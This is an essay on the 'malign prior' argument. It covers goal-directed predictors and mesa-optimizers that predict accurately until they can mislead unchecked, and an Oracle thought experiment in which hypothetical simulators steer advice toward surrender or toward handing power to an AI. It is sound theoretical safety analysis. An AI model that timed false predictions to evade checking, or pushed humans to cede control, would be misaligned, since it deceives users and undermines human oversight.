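The defender was content with any computable predictor that worked well, and pointed out that scientists also mostly use approximations that are easy to compute. The critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, without counting the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The theory of evolution, for example, doesn't become less plausible because biologists need complicated models to apply it.

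The defender also doubted that the search would find another inductor, because a general inductor that runs some program P is rarely the shortest way to write P. The critic thought that a description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than an inductor.

Both claims can be true, because the inductor doesn't need to contain a description of the world. It can learn one from the data. Suppose the best direct program takes 10,000 bits, and an inductor takes 500. If the inductor's own prior gives the world a weight of 2^(−9,000), it will lose about 9,000 bits in prediction errors while it learns. Its total is 9,500, and it wins by 500 bits. If its prior is no better than the user's, its total is 10,500, and it loses by the same amount. So the dispute depends on whether a short, fast program can have a substantially better prior than the one the user started with. (The inductor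 also has to do its learning within T steps.)

A good inductor doesn't need goals, but the critic worried that one might have them, and asked how the defender could know that it didn't. The defender relied on the error bound. The critic replied that such bounds are asymptotic or concern averages, so a predictor with goals could wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. It could also lie about the results of actions that the user was unlikely to take, since nobody would find out. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such predictors.

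The defender corrected the claim that the bound is asymptotic, noting that it limits the total error over all the data. The critic already knew this and said it didn't help, because a predictor that is nearly always right stays far below the limit and can choose when to be wrong. If the limit is 1,000 bits, a false prediction at odds of a thousand to one uses up only about 10.

The critic is right on this narrow question, because an error bound counts mistakes regardless of the reasons for them. But the critic showed only that the bound doesn't prevent a goal-directed predictor from getting most of the weight, not that one would get it. The defender also conceded that the guarantee assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas on real hardware they might try to interfere with the computer.

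### Neural networks

Christiano has extended the argument to neural networks, which make predictions by passing numbers through layers of simple operations. Training adjusts the weights in these operations to fit the data. Many different settings of the weights may fit equally well, so the network's design and the training method together act as an implicit prior over the possible results.

According to Christiano, this implicit prior is poor, just like the prior obtained by choosing a random program. An agent with time to think can do better, for example by considering only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter. Training may therefore produce a network that contains such an agent, much as the Solomonoff prior may give weight to a program that contains a civilisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk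 and colleagues, 2019) uses the term mesa-optimization for any case in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. Christiano fears that the agent will predict well as long as this serves its goals, then do something catastrophic when nobody can check its predictions. He is unsure how serious the problem is in practice, but sees a reasonable chance that it will matter.

Steiner accepts that the Solomonoff prior is malign but denies that the problem has "echoes" in approximations of this kind. He argues that a network of fixed size can't run another universe, so there is no reason for its output to depend on what the inhabitants of one would do. Working out their influence by abstract reasoning, without running their program, is also very hard. He allows that large networks may contain optimizers, but says they would be there because planning and pursuing goals is a good way to solve problems.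 In the Solomonoff prior, by contrast, he thinks the simulators matter because of their computing power.

Neither Steiner nor Christiano supports his view with an experiment. They disagree less about networks than about which part of the original argument its conclusion depends on. If it depends on the simulators' computing power, Steiner is right that a network of ordinary size has nothing comparable. But if it depends on their better prior, a small agent could have that too, and Christiano's comparison doesn't need another universe.

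The type of network may also matter. Taylor says the original problem applies to sufficiently large convolutional networks, which use the same weights at every position in a layer, much as the Game of Life applies the same rules to every cell. A few weights can therefore specify a huge computation. Christiano thinks that networks without such sharing are probably benign, because every additional step needs its own weights, so the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the computation. The speed prior would penalize a universe that took 2^200 steps by 200 bits, but a network without sharing would need something like 2^200 weights to run it.

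Bushnaq has since tried to make the comparison with program-based priors exact. In *Proof idea* (2025), he sketched an argument that Bayesian learning on neural networks is close to a Solomonoff prior with limited computation. His longer treatment that September replaces program length with a volume, which is the fraction of networks that make nearly the same predictions as a given predictor when all their weights are chosen at random from some range. A fraction of 2^(−1,000) gives that predictor about the same prior weight as a 1,000-bit program. With this substitution, Bushnaq derives an error bound for networks much like the one for cut-off induction, and it holds even when the new data differ in kind from the training data.

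The bound doesn't show that the two priors favour the same predictors. Bushnaq expects that a universal machine with enough time and memory can imitate any network if its program includes a description of the network's design. He thinks the reverse is false for networks in general, since some can't imitate a universal machine. It might hold for transformers, the usual design for language models, when they write out intermediate steps, but proving this was harder than he expected. His result also concerns Bayesian learning, which considers every setting of the weights, whereas people train real networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting step by step. The discussion in *deep learning is cheap solomonoff induction* also points out that gradient descent may not favour the same predictors as Bayesian learning.

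## Can anyone infer what the simulators want?

Some people extend the argument to computable priors or neural networks. Matolcsi goes further and drops the weighting of programs. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi replaces the user of the prior with an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe if they make a given decision.

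In Matolcsi's story, humanity is close to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation that demands territory. People ask the Oracle how likely it is that, in ten years, their President will approve of how they handled the crisis if they fight, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war, and the aliens' terms are harsh and unjust, so war looks much more likely to earn the President's approval.

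But the Oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating just the Oracle and its inputs takes little computing power, so a civilisation that cared about such decisions could run millions of simulations for every real Oracle. One natural reason would be to influence the real ones. A real Oracle can't tell whether it is simulated, so its predictions depend on what it thinks the simulated Oracles will see next, and the simulators control what those Oracles see.

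The Oracle then works out which kinds of civilisation are likely to exist. It concludes that human values are rather unusual and that the aliens' values are common, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They will show a disappointed President to any Oracle that recommends war and a satisfied one to any that recommends surrender. The Oracle therefore reports that surrender is more likely to earn approval.

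One reader thought the Oracle had made an elementary error in concluding that it was simulated, and was pursuing a reward inside the simulation. Matolcsi replied that most beings in the Oracle's position really are simulated, and that the Oracle doesn't want approval but only reports what it expects to observe. The people who asked were mistaken to treat its answers as information about their own world.

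The Oracle and the people can also disagree about how likely they are to be in a simulation. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle answers that this would be a good point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him. Suppose each real crisis has one full simulation with farmers in it, and a million simulations of the Oracle alone. The farmer could only be in the real crisis or the full simulation, so he puts his chance of being simulated at one half. The Oracle could also be in any of the million others, so it puts its own chance at about 99.9999 percent.

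### Does the general argument need a prior?

Matolcsi's version counts simulations, so it seems to need no prior over programs. Wyeth at first doubted both this version and the standard argument, reasoning that intuitive estimates of description length are too easy to get wrong. Wyeth did accept that Matolcsi had generalised the argument correctly.

Counting simulations works only if there are finitely many Oracles. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and the fraction that are simulated is then undefined without a rule for how much each one counts. Matolcsi acknowledges this and offers the Solomonoff prior as one such rule. The general argument therefore needs some rule of this kind in an infinite universe, though it doesn't have to be the Solomonoff prior. The share of simulators who favour the aliens needs one too, since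 there may also be infinitely many simulators.

### Agents with any goal want computing power

A commenter on Matolcsi's post accepted that we may well be in a simulation, but denied that we can learn anything about our universe from this. The simulation hypothesis is compatible with every observation, so the commenter considered it too general to be useful. Computing power helps with almost any goal, so agents with almost any values could end up running simulations. Being in a simulation is therefore equally good evidence for nearly every set of values. The commenter thought that in most cases no amount of computation would let the Oracle find out what its simulators wanted, and that in general the probabilities might not be well defined.

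Matolcsi agreed that the Oracle's conclusion about the aliens was speculative. But a superintelligent machine could run its own simulations, and Matolcsi expects it would learn at least something about how simulators' values are distributed. Any information at all would be enough for the argument.

We can test the objection with Bayes' theorem. Let v be some set of values. The probability that simulators hold those values, given that the Oracle is in a simulation, is

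P(v | simulated) = P(simulated | v) × P(v) ÷ P(simulated).

If the commenter is right, P(simulated | v) is the same for every v. It then equals P(simulated), so the two cancel and P(v | simulated) = P(v). Learning that it is in a simulation would therefore not change the probabilities the Oracle assigns to its simulators' possible values, and those need not be equal. If it already thought that 60 percent of civilisations able to run simulations would side with the aliens, it would still think so. Similarly, almost every adult can write, so a handwritten note reveals little about its author's nationality, but that doesn't make the author as likely to come from Iceland as from India.

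The objection therefore works only if the Oracle's initial probabilities are equal for simulators who would reward war and simulators who would reward peace. The commenter's remark about undefined probabilities doesn't show that they are, because having no probabilities isn't the same as having equal ones. In the standard argument, the Solomonoff prior also makes the probabilities well defined, even if nobody can work them out.

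P(simulated | v) probably also differs between values. Many civilisations would have no reason to use computing power on an Oracle in someone else's universe, even if almost all of them want computing power. A civilisation that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from the Oracle's decision, but one that wants as much of something as possible to exist anywhere might gain a great deal. Suppose the two sides' values are equally common, but simulators who favour peace run three simulations for every one run by simulators who favour war. Then 75 percent of simulated Oracles have simulators who favour peace.

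We might also be able to infer a simulation's purpose from its content. In the comments on the forum post *our reality a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer* (2025), one reader argues that simulators who only wanted to learn what kind of AI humans would create would not simulate the Earth down to its butterflies, because they could use the same resources to run many more, simpler simulations. Another replies that we don't know how detailed our simulation is, since people see trees in their dreams and take them to be real. If simulators can make us believe in detail that isn't there, we can infer little about what they want from the detail we seem to see.

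The moment at which someone is simulated may be more informative. Matolcsi assumes that simulators spend about as much computing power on whole-Earth simulations as on short simulations of the moments that interest them. Few people think about the simulation hypothesis, and those who do spend little time on it. If simulators want to know how young civilisations think about it, moments spent thinking about it will make up a much larger share of the short simulations than of the whole-Earth ones. Matolcsi therefore thinks people are more likely to be in a short simulation while writing about simulations than while relaxing on a beach.

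The same reasoning applies to the Oracle. Suppose a historian's simulation covers a million hours of the Oracle's work, while a tamperer's covers only the hour of the crucial decision. If both groups use the same total computing power, and every simulated hour takes the same amount, there will be a million tampering simulations of that hour for each historical one. Harmless simulations could then vastly outnumber tampering ones in general, but not at the crucial decision. An Oracle facing such a decision might reasonably infer that its simulators intend to tamper, but it still wouldn't know which answer they wanted.

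### How much does the Oracle need to know?

Suppose that in the real world the President will approve with a probability of 0.8 after war and 0.3 after peace. Let s be the probability that the Oracle is in a simulation whose makers tamper with the outcome, and let q be the share of those simulators who reward peace. These simulators always show approval after peace and disapproval after war. The others do the opposite. The Oracle's predictions are then

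P(approval after war) = 0.8(1 − s) + s(1 − q)

P(approval after peace) = 0.3(1 − s) + sq.

The Oracle favours peace when the second figure is larger, which happens when

q > 1/2 + 0.5(1 − s)/(2s).

The 0.5 on the right is the difference between 0.8 and 0.3. At s = 0.9, q has to exceed about 0.53. If q is 0.6, the predicted probability of approval is 0.44 after war and 0.57 after peace, so the simulators have changed the advice. If q is exactly one half, the figures are 0.53 and 0.48, and the advice is still war. Replacing the 0.5 with a smaller difference shows what happens when the real decision is close:

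| Probability of being in a tampering simulation (s) | Share who must reward peace, if war leads by 0.5 | Share who must reward peace, if war leads by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | impossible | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.503 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.5003 |

Matolcsi's claim that any information is enough is therefore nearly right when s is close to 1. For the Oracle with a million simulations, the advice would change if 50.00003 percent of the simulators favoured peace. At s = 0.5, the Oracle needs good evidence that three quarters of them do. If s is below one third and war leads by 0.5, the advice stays the same even if every tampering simulator rewards peace. The objection from generality is much stronger when s is moderate than when it is high, because at high s it requires the simulators' preferences to balance almost exactly.

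Simulators who don't tamper don't count towards s, because their simulations show the President's real response. If the Oracle is 90 percent sure it is in a simulation, but only a third of simulators tamper, s is 0.3 and the advice doesn't change.

So far, q could mean either the actual share of simulators who reward peace or the Oracle's best estimate of it. An Oracle that has to guess uses its estimate. If it assigns equal probability to shares of 0.1 and 0.9, its estimate is 0.5 and it recommends war. Even if the simulators are almost unanimous, they have no influence on the advice when the Oracle can't tell whether most of them favor peace or war.

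A user who has the exact values of the Solomonoff prior doesn't need to guess what the simulators want. If most of the simulators' weight favours peace, the user's prediction shifts towards peace even if nobody can explain why. So even if the simulators' values are unknowable, the objection works against the exact prior only if their preferences actually balance.

They balance more closely when more civilisations share the weight. Suppose n civilisations have equal weight and each is as likely to favour war as peace, independently of the others. The actual share q will typically differ from one half by about 0.5/√n. With 300 civilisations, the typical difference is about 0.03, roughly enough to change the advice at s = 0.9. Half the time, though, the difference will favour war and the advice will stay the same. With a million civilisations, the typical difference is 0.0005, which can change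 the advice only if s is at least about 0.998.

However, the simplest civilisation may have most of the weight under the Solomonoff prior, as Xu suggests. If one civilisation that favours peace has 80 percent of the simulators' weight, the advice changes once s exceeds about 0.45. An exact balance then seems unlikely, but we still couldn't predict which way the advice would move.

### What nearly all simulators might want

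Matolcsi also replies that the Oracle doesn't need to know which values are common, because whatever the simulators want, they share an interest in getting humanity to hand power to an AI that estimates the values of all possible simulators and then serves those values.

Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of simulator, each wanting something different. None of them gets anything if humans keep control, but each kind gets a thousandth of humanity's resources if humans hand over power and the AI divides those resources equally. Every simulator therefore has a reason to reward the handover, and none has to know about the others or negotiate with them. The Oracle can conclude that q is close to 1 without any idea which kind is simulating it.

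In the real world, a President would probably be appalled by a decision to hand over power. Suppose the probability of approval there is 0.8 if humans keep power and 0.01 if they hand it over. If every tampering simulator rewards the handover, the Oracle will favour it once s exceeds about 0.44. This answers the objection even if we know nothing about the values of any particular simulator.

It is less clear that all simulators would agree. Some might share human values and prefer to leave humans in control. Others might care more about stopping their rivals from getting what they want than about achieving their own goals. An AI that spent a thousandth of its resources on one simulator's goal and another thousandth on something that simulator hated might do more harm than good in that simulator's view. The AI also has to estimate the distribution of values, which the commenter thought was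 impossible. A poor estimate would still give many simulators more than they would get from humans, but the worse the estimate, the less reason they would have to reward the handover.

Reasoning from what almost any agent would want can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that hardly anyone runs simulations. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, starts from the fact that a simulated civilisation's own simulations use computing power in every layer below. The computers in the unsimulated world at the bottom are finite, so they can't support endless layers. Eventually they will fail, or someone in a lower layer will shut down a simulation to protect their own world. No civilisation can be sure it is at the bottom, so any that wants to survive has a reason not to create simulated worlds whose inhabitants might create more.

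This is a weaker reason not to simulate the Oracle. A simulation that contains a single machine and lasts only long enough to show it a President's verdict gives anyone inside little opportunity to create further simulations. Simulators in the standard argument also don't face this danger. Nobody can shut down their program, because the true values of the prior don't depend on anyone running it. But they might not know that, and might still be too cautious to simulate anyone.

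### Can we trust evidence from inside a simulation?

The Oracle bases its ideas about civilisations partly on its observations of humans and aliens. If it is in a simulation, the simulators supplied those observations. The more confident it becomes that it is simulated, the less it can rely on the evidence that led it to this conclusion.

Philosophers have debated the same difficulty in Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003. According to Bostrom, we should take seriously the possibility that we are simulated unless we are confident that advanced civilisations are extremely rare or almost never simulate their ancestors. Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that this requires us to trust some of our evidence while doubting the rest. He considers three claims:

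- We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
- Our evidence doesn't support any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have physically real hands.
- We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

These claims can't all be true. If our evidence about computers is good, the third claim implies that our evidence about our hands is good too, which contradicts the second. Birch rejects the second claim, which Bostrom's argument needs. He thinks rejecting the first wouldn't save the argument either, and he finds it hard to see how the third could be false.

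A common reply is that it doesn't matter whether our evidence is accurate. If it is, Bostrom's argument works as it stands, and if it is misleading because we are simulated, then we are simulated anyway. Birch answers that the argument doesn't work as it stands in the first case, because assuming that our evidence is accurate makes it much less likely that we are simulated. Suppose nine simulated people and one real person all seem to have physical hands. Before assuming anything about the evidence, each should be 90 percent confident of being simulated. But only the real person has physical hands, so anyone who assumes that their evidence is accurate should conclude that they are real.

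The same problem affects conclusions about motives. A commenter in a discussion of Birch's paper pointed out that Bostrom can say something about the simulators' motives because they are supposed to be our descendants, who might be curious about their ancestors. If the simulators are aliens with incomprehensible amounts of computing power, we can't say what they would want to simulate, and we lose our reason for thinking they would simulate us. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds that anything we discover about computing might be true only of the simulated resources in our world.

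This problem is less serious for the Oracle than it looks. Simulators who want to influence a real Oracle have to give their simulated Oracles the same evidence it has, or the real Oracle won't mistake itself for one of them. So an Oracle in such a simulation has accurate evidence about some real universe and the humans and aliens in it. But that universe may not be the simulators' own, and its two civilisations are a very small sample from which to infer what others are like.

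The standard argument is also less exposed to Birch's objection, because it starts from the set of all programs instead of from observations. Whether short programs contain civilisations that tamper with the prior is a mathematical question, and its answer doesn't depend on whether we are simulated. But so far we can't answer it by mathematics alone and have to rely on the example of our own universe. If we doubt our evidence about physics, we should also be less confident that the prior contains simulators.

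Another version of the simulation argument doesn't use our evidence about computers to judge whether we are simulated. In a simple example, one real world and nine simulations each have a camera, and only one of the ten cameras produces our data. Before seeing the data, we have no reason to think the real camera is more likely to produce them than any particular simulated one. The ten possibilities are therefore equally probable, and in nine of them we are in a simulation. The data fit all ten, so seeing them doesn't change the odds.

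This version depends on treating the ten arrangements as equally probable because they have the same structure, but it isn't always obvious which differences in structure matter. The Solomonoff prior instead weights each arrangement by the number of bits needed to specify it. If each simulated camera takes 10 more bits to specify than the real one, all nine together have less than 1 percent of the weight. The outcome therefore depends on the same unknown lengths of pointers and output channels as the standard argument.

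### Should we take simulations seriously in the first place?

Schwarz (2026), in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks that we should give very little credence to being simulated. No observation could rule out that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, and we can reject that possibility only because we thought it extremely improbable to begin with. Schwarz rejects simulations on the same grounds, since they either make our experiences deceptive or add a layer of reality that we have no access to. He admits that this begs the question against someone who believes that we are simulated, but he doesn't think we should argue with sceptics on their own terms.

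He mainly argues against the principle that if many beings have the same experiences as we do, we are equally likely to be any of them. Physicists have considered the possibility of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random movements of matter. Suppose physics implies that far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people have exactly our experiences. The principle then implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains. But the same physics also implies that we live on a planet orbiting a star, and Boltzmann brains do not.

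Let F be everything we think we know about the physical world, and let B be the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. F and B can't both be true, so P(B and F) = 0. But the principle makes P(B | F) high, and

P(B and F) = P(B | F) × P(F).

P(F) must therefore be zero. We have to give up either nearly everything we know about physics or the principle that led to this result. Schwarz rejects the principle and thinks the simulation argument fails for the same reason.

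Schwarz considers a way to avoid the problem that is available for simulations but not for Boltzmann brains. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that simulated people can be right about ordinary objects, because a simulated tree that plays the role of a tree is a real tree to them. If so, simulated people can trust most of what they learn about the world and are wrong only in believing that nothing lies beyond it. Schwarz is not convinced, but he allows that if Chalmers is right, it may be coherent to believe on empirical grounds that we are in a simulation. He still finds this belief implausible, because he thinks we should also trust our usual methods when they lead us to conclude that there is no extra layer.

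In the Oracle's case, Schwarz's view would make s tiny, and the simulators' preferences would hardly matter unless the real decision was very close. But people who use the Solomonoff prior can't choose to give sceptical hypotheses a low probability, because a program's prior probability doesn't depend on how strange a world it describes. If Schwarz is right, this would be a defect in the prior, but his argument shows only that giving simulators much weight would be a mistake, not that the prior gives them little.

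Schwarz also argues that our experiences count against simulation because they are rich and coherent, while most programs that simulated a person would produce poorer, more chaotic experiences. The obvious reply is that the people running a simulation would want it to be coherent, but he asks why we should assume anyone is running it. The computer might have formed by chance, and even if someone built it, he doesn't see why we should have any opinion about their aims before we have evidence.

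The standard argument doesn't need any such assumption about the aims of simulators in general, because the user's data have already eliminated the programs that produce something chaotic. But simulators who favour war and simulators who favour peace copy the same data until the decision, so the data can't show what the remaining simulators will do next. The objection from generality is right about this. If one side has more weight at the moment of decision, it must have started with more, or more of its members must have chosen to serve this user.

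### Is this a Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises an enormous reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always make the reward large enough to outweigh the improbability. Anyone who decides by multiplying probabilities by payoffs would apparently have to pay.

One of Matolcsi's readers thought the Oracle was open to the same trick. A mugger could ask it for $5 and promise infinite resources outside the simulation, or threaten to simulate everyone on Earth being tortured forever if it refused. In the reader's view, agents that took such arguments seriously would not survive for long. Someone could use the argument to make an AI say racial slurs, for example, and developers would train that behaviour out of commercial language models long before they built a superintelligent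 one. The reader added that, without evidence, obeying the supposed simulators is as likely to be punished as rewarded.

Matolcsi answered that complete ignorance about what simulators want isn't a good enough defence, because simulators would still favour handing power to an AI that serves them. The reader replied that simulators who don't exist have no leverage, and suggested that the Oracle might just as well be in a simulation that humans run after winning the war, to counteract the aliens' influence. Those humans would reward war. Matolcsi agreed that training wouldn't produce an Oracle like the one in the story, and called the scenario mostly a fun thought experiment.

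The comparison with Pascal's mugging is misleading in one respect. The Oracle isn't seeking a reward, and the formula for its advice contains only probabilities, so promising it more resources or threatening it with worse torture makes no difference unless this changes s or q. In Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability matters because the payoff is huge, whereas in the worked case the simulators can't change the advice unless their probability is substantial.

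But a mugger might be able to raise s by claiming a huge number of simulations instead of a huge reward. Suppose the Oracle assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to living in a universe with 10^15 simulated copies of itself, and is otherwise sure that it lives in an ordinary universe with one Oracle. If it multiplies each universe's probability by the number of Oracles in it, the odds that it is simulated are a million to one. If the mugger claims 10^30 copies instead, the odds rise by a factor of 10^15, unless the Oracle finds the larger claim less believable by the same factor.

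The Solomonoff prior limits this trick. Each copy needs its own pointer, and the pointers' weights add up to at most 1, so the copies together can't outweigh the program for their universe without any pointer. They can still outweigh the honest program if its own pointer is long, as in Wei Dai's example of the trillion copies of Predictoria. But once they have offset the length of that pointer, the mugger gains nothing by claiming more copies. Matolcsi's general argument has no such limit unless the measure that replaces the Solomonoff prior provides one.

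## Does conservation of expected evidence block the argument?

The commenter who thought the simulation hypothesis was too general to reveal anyone's values complained that it "predicts everything". This suggests the further objection that if a hypothesis fits whatever we observe, no observation seems to give us a reason to believe it.

The relevant rule of probability got its name from *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. His main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as proof of guilt too. Yudkowsky points out that this is a mathematical error as well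 as an injustice, because if a virtuous life makes guilt more likely, a wicked life must make it less likely.

In general, a person's credence in a hypothesis H must equal the average of the credences they expect to have after seeing the evidence, with each possible observation e weighted by its probability:

P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H | e), summed over the possible observations e.

Conservation of expected evidence holds because exactly one of the observations will occur. P(H) is therefore the sum of P(H and e) over all of them, and each P(H and e) equals P(e) × P(H | e) by the definition of conditional probability.

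According to LessWrong's wiki entry, *conservation of expected evidence* is also called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations, and it governs the size of a change in belief as well as its direction. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of a theory and thinks there is a 95 percent chance of a result that would make them 94 percent sure. Other results must then reduce their confidence to 14 percent on average, since 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.9.

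Nobody mentions this law in the threads under Matolcsi's post or nostalgebraist's. In another forum discussion, a commenter suspected that violations of it caused many of the errors in reasoning about simulations, but did not work out the details. The objection can be reconstructed in two ways, one about what the user can learn from the evidence and one about whether simulators can steer someone who expects them to try.

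### When every observation fits

A simulation could contain anything, so any observation is compatible with the user being in one. A user who counted every observation as evidence of a simulation would be reasoning like the witch-trial accusers Spee described. So no observation supports the simulation hypothesis, and the user has no reason to believe it.

The standard argument can hold even if everything before the last clause is true. Suppose the simulators' program and the honest program give the next observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is then 1, so the observation counts neither for nor against the simulators, and the odds don't change. If a shorter program gave the simulators odds of a thousand to one before the observation, they have the same odds after it. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, these odds come from weighting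 programs by length, not from anything the user observed.

Some arguments about simulators would violate conservation of expected evidence, though. Yudkowsky considers someone who says that God stays hidden to test our faith. If God's absence from view is evidence for God, then the miracles in the Bible must be evidence against. Likewise, anyone who takes the lack of visible interference as a sign of careful simulators must accept that a voice from the sky would make simulators less likely. Matolcsi's Oracle doesn't make this mistake. It remembers no supernatural interventions and concludes only that some might still occur after its decision.

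There is also an ambiguity in the claim that the simulation hypothesis predicts everything. A single hypothesis can't give every outcome a high probability. There are 1,024 possible strings of ten bits, so a hypothesis that treats them all alike gives each a probability of 1/1,024. It loses 10 bits to a program that predicts the right string with certainty, and another 10 bits for the next ten observations. A simulation hypothesis that really was this general would soon have almost no weight. The simulators in the standard argument keep their weight by being specific: they copy one user's data and get it right. "Predicts everything" describes the whole collection of possible simulations, most of which the data have eliminated. (Schwarz, who thinks coherent experiences like ours are more likely outside a simulation, denies that the likelihood ratio is 1 for the collection as a whole.)

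The influence update is a harder case because the simulators do gain weight from the user's data. In the earlier example, an honest program divided its weight equally among 2^40 users, while the simulators served only the 32 worth influencing and gained 35 bits for each. All 32 users will move towards believing in simulators, which looks like the kind of predictable shift that the law rules out.

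The argument is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. Suppose the simulators have a prior weight of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, and the honest program has nearly all the rest. The probability that the data belong to one of the 32 important users is then about 2^(−30) from the simulators plus 2^(−35) from the honest program. An important user will therefore give the simulators a probability of 32/33, or 97 percent, and everyone else will give them zero. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each user's data are under the prior, is still 2^(−30).

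So the law holds even though all 32 users who matter are nearly certain that they are dealing with simulators. A very small chance of a huge rise in the simulators' weight balances a near certainty of a very small fall. The law fixes only the average over all users, and the simulators don't care about their weight among the other trillion.

### Steering someone who expects it

Yudkowsky also concludes from the law that no plan can let you expect to become more confident of a fixed proposition. The simulators seem to have such a plan, since they want the user to predict a 1 and the user knows it. But if the user's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, the present prediction should already account for any influence the user can foresee. The simulators would then be unable to shift it further.

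The trouble is that the present prediction already includes the push. Suppose a user gives half the weight to simulators whose program says that the next bit will be a 1 with probability 0.9, and half to an honest program that gives a probability of 0.1. The user predicts a 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. What happens next depends on the bit:

| Next bit | User's probability | Honest program's probability | Simulators' weight afterwards |
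|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the user's own probabilities, the simulators' expected weight after the next bit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This equals their current weight, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

Suppose the honest program is true. A 1 will then appear one time in ten, and the simulators' expected weight after the bit arrives is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. (If the simulators' program is true, their expected weight is 0.82, and since the user thinks the two programs equally likely, the average is again 0.5.) The evidence will tend to correct the user, but the user's first prediction gave a 1 a probability of 0.5, which was too high by 0.4. If the user would act on any probability of a 1 above 0.3, the simulators get what they want before the bit arrives.

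Conservation of expected evidence therefore relates the user's beliefs today to the beliefs the user expects to have tomorrow. It doesn't involve the true probabilities, so someone can obey it perfectly and be badly wrong. One of Matolcsi's readers made much the same complaint about the Oracle, without referring to the law. The reader wrote that people think they have a machine that predicts the real world, but they actually have a defective one that does well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one.

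The correction may also come too late by design. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Adversaria waits to intervene until just after an important decision.

Sometimes the correction never comes. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post imagines a user who reads in the prior's output that the vacuum of space will collapse within five minutes, destroying everything, unless the user carries out a series of actions that happens to rewrite the user's goals. The honest program predicts that the world will carry on whatever the user does, and the simulators' program predicts that it will carry on if the user obeys. If the user obeys, the user's goals change, and the world carries on as both programs predicted. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a user who began with half the weight on simulators still has half the weight on them.

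Even if nobody can shift a coherent person's average belief, someone can still change what that person does. Suppose a president will sign a treaty only if it seems at least 50 percent likely to be fair, and currently puts the chance at 30 percent. Someone who wants a signature arranges a test that every fair treaty passes, along with three out of every seven unfair ones. The president knows how the test works. The treaty passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If it passes, the president thinks it exactly 50 percent likely to be fair and signs. If it fails, the president's estimate drops to zero. The average is still 0.3, but the president now signs six times in ten instead of never. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. Simulators have less control than this, since they choose the evidence only within their own programs, but the example shows that a fixed average belief doesn't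 imply a fixed decision.

### Importance as evidence

The law is a serious problem for arguments that count an expected fact as evidence a second time. Matolcsi's post may contain such an argument. Matolcsi accepts that the probability of being in a short simulation changes from minute to minute, since simulators would find some moments more interesting than others. Matolcsi puts it below 50 percent on the beach, but considers a short simulation the most likely explanation when at the desk writing the post. One reader said the post was the first thing to suggest to them that the degree to which they were in a simulation might depend on the situation.

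Suppose that on Monday, on the beach, Matolcsi puts the probability at 0.3, but firmly plans to write about simulations on Tuesday and knows that the estimate will then be 0.9. Under conservation of expected evidence, Monday's credence should equal the expected credence on Tuesday, so either Monday's should be 0.9 or Tuesday's should stay at 0.3.

Someone who ignored conservation of expected evidence could lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if its holder is in a short simulation. Matolcsi would think $30 a fair price for it on Monday and $90 on Tuesday. A trader could buy the ticket from Matolcsi on Monday, sell it back on Tuesday and make $60 without taking a view about simulations.

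Matolcsi would refuse the offer. In the post, Matolcsi turns down a similar one, a $100 bet on whether a message thanking the author for their work will soon appear in the sky, despite giving such a message a decent chance. Money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end, so Matolcsi bets almost as if the world were real. Matolcsi avoids the loss by not betting according to these probabilities. The Oracle can't avoid it this way, because its job is to report probabilities and other people act on them.

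A better defence of the changing probabilities is that the law applies to a fixed proposition, and "I am now in a short simulation" may not be one, just as "today is Tuesday" isn't. Suppose the simulators start nine of Matolcsi's short branches on Tuesday morning, each with a copy of Matolcsi who remembers the beach. On Monday there was one Matolcsi, who was not in a branch. On Tuesday there are ten, nine of whom are in branches. Each could reasonably assign a probability of 0.9 to being in a branch, even though the right answer on Monday was zero and anybody who knew the simulators' plans could have foreseen the change. The one-line proof doesn't settle whether the law should apply when people are copied, which is a question about how to reason about one's own location. In *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), a post about ways of misusing the law, Abram Demski admits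 to having probably worked with a wrong version of it for some time.

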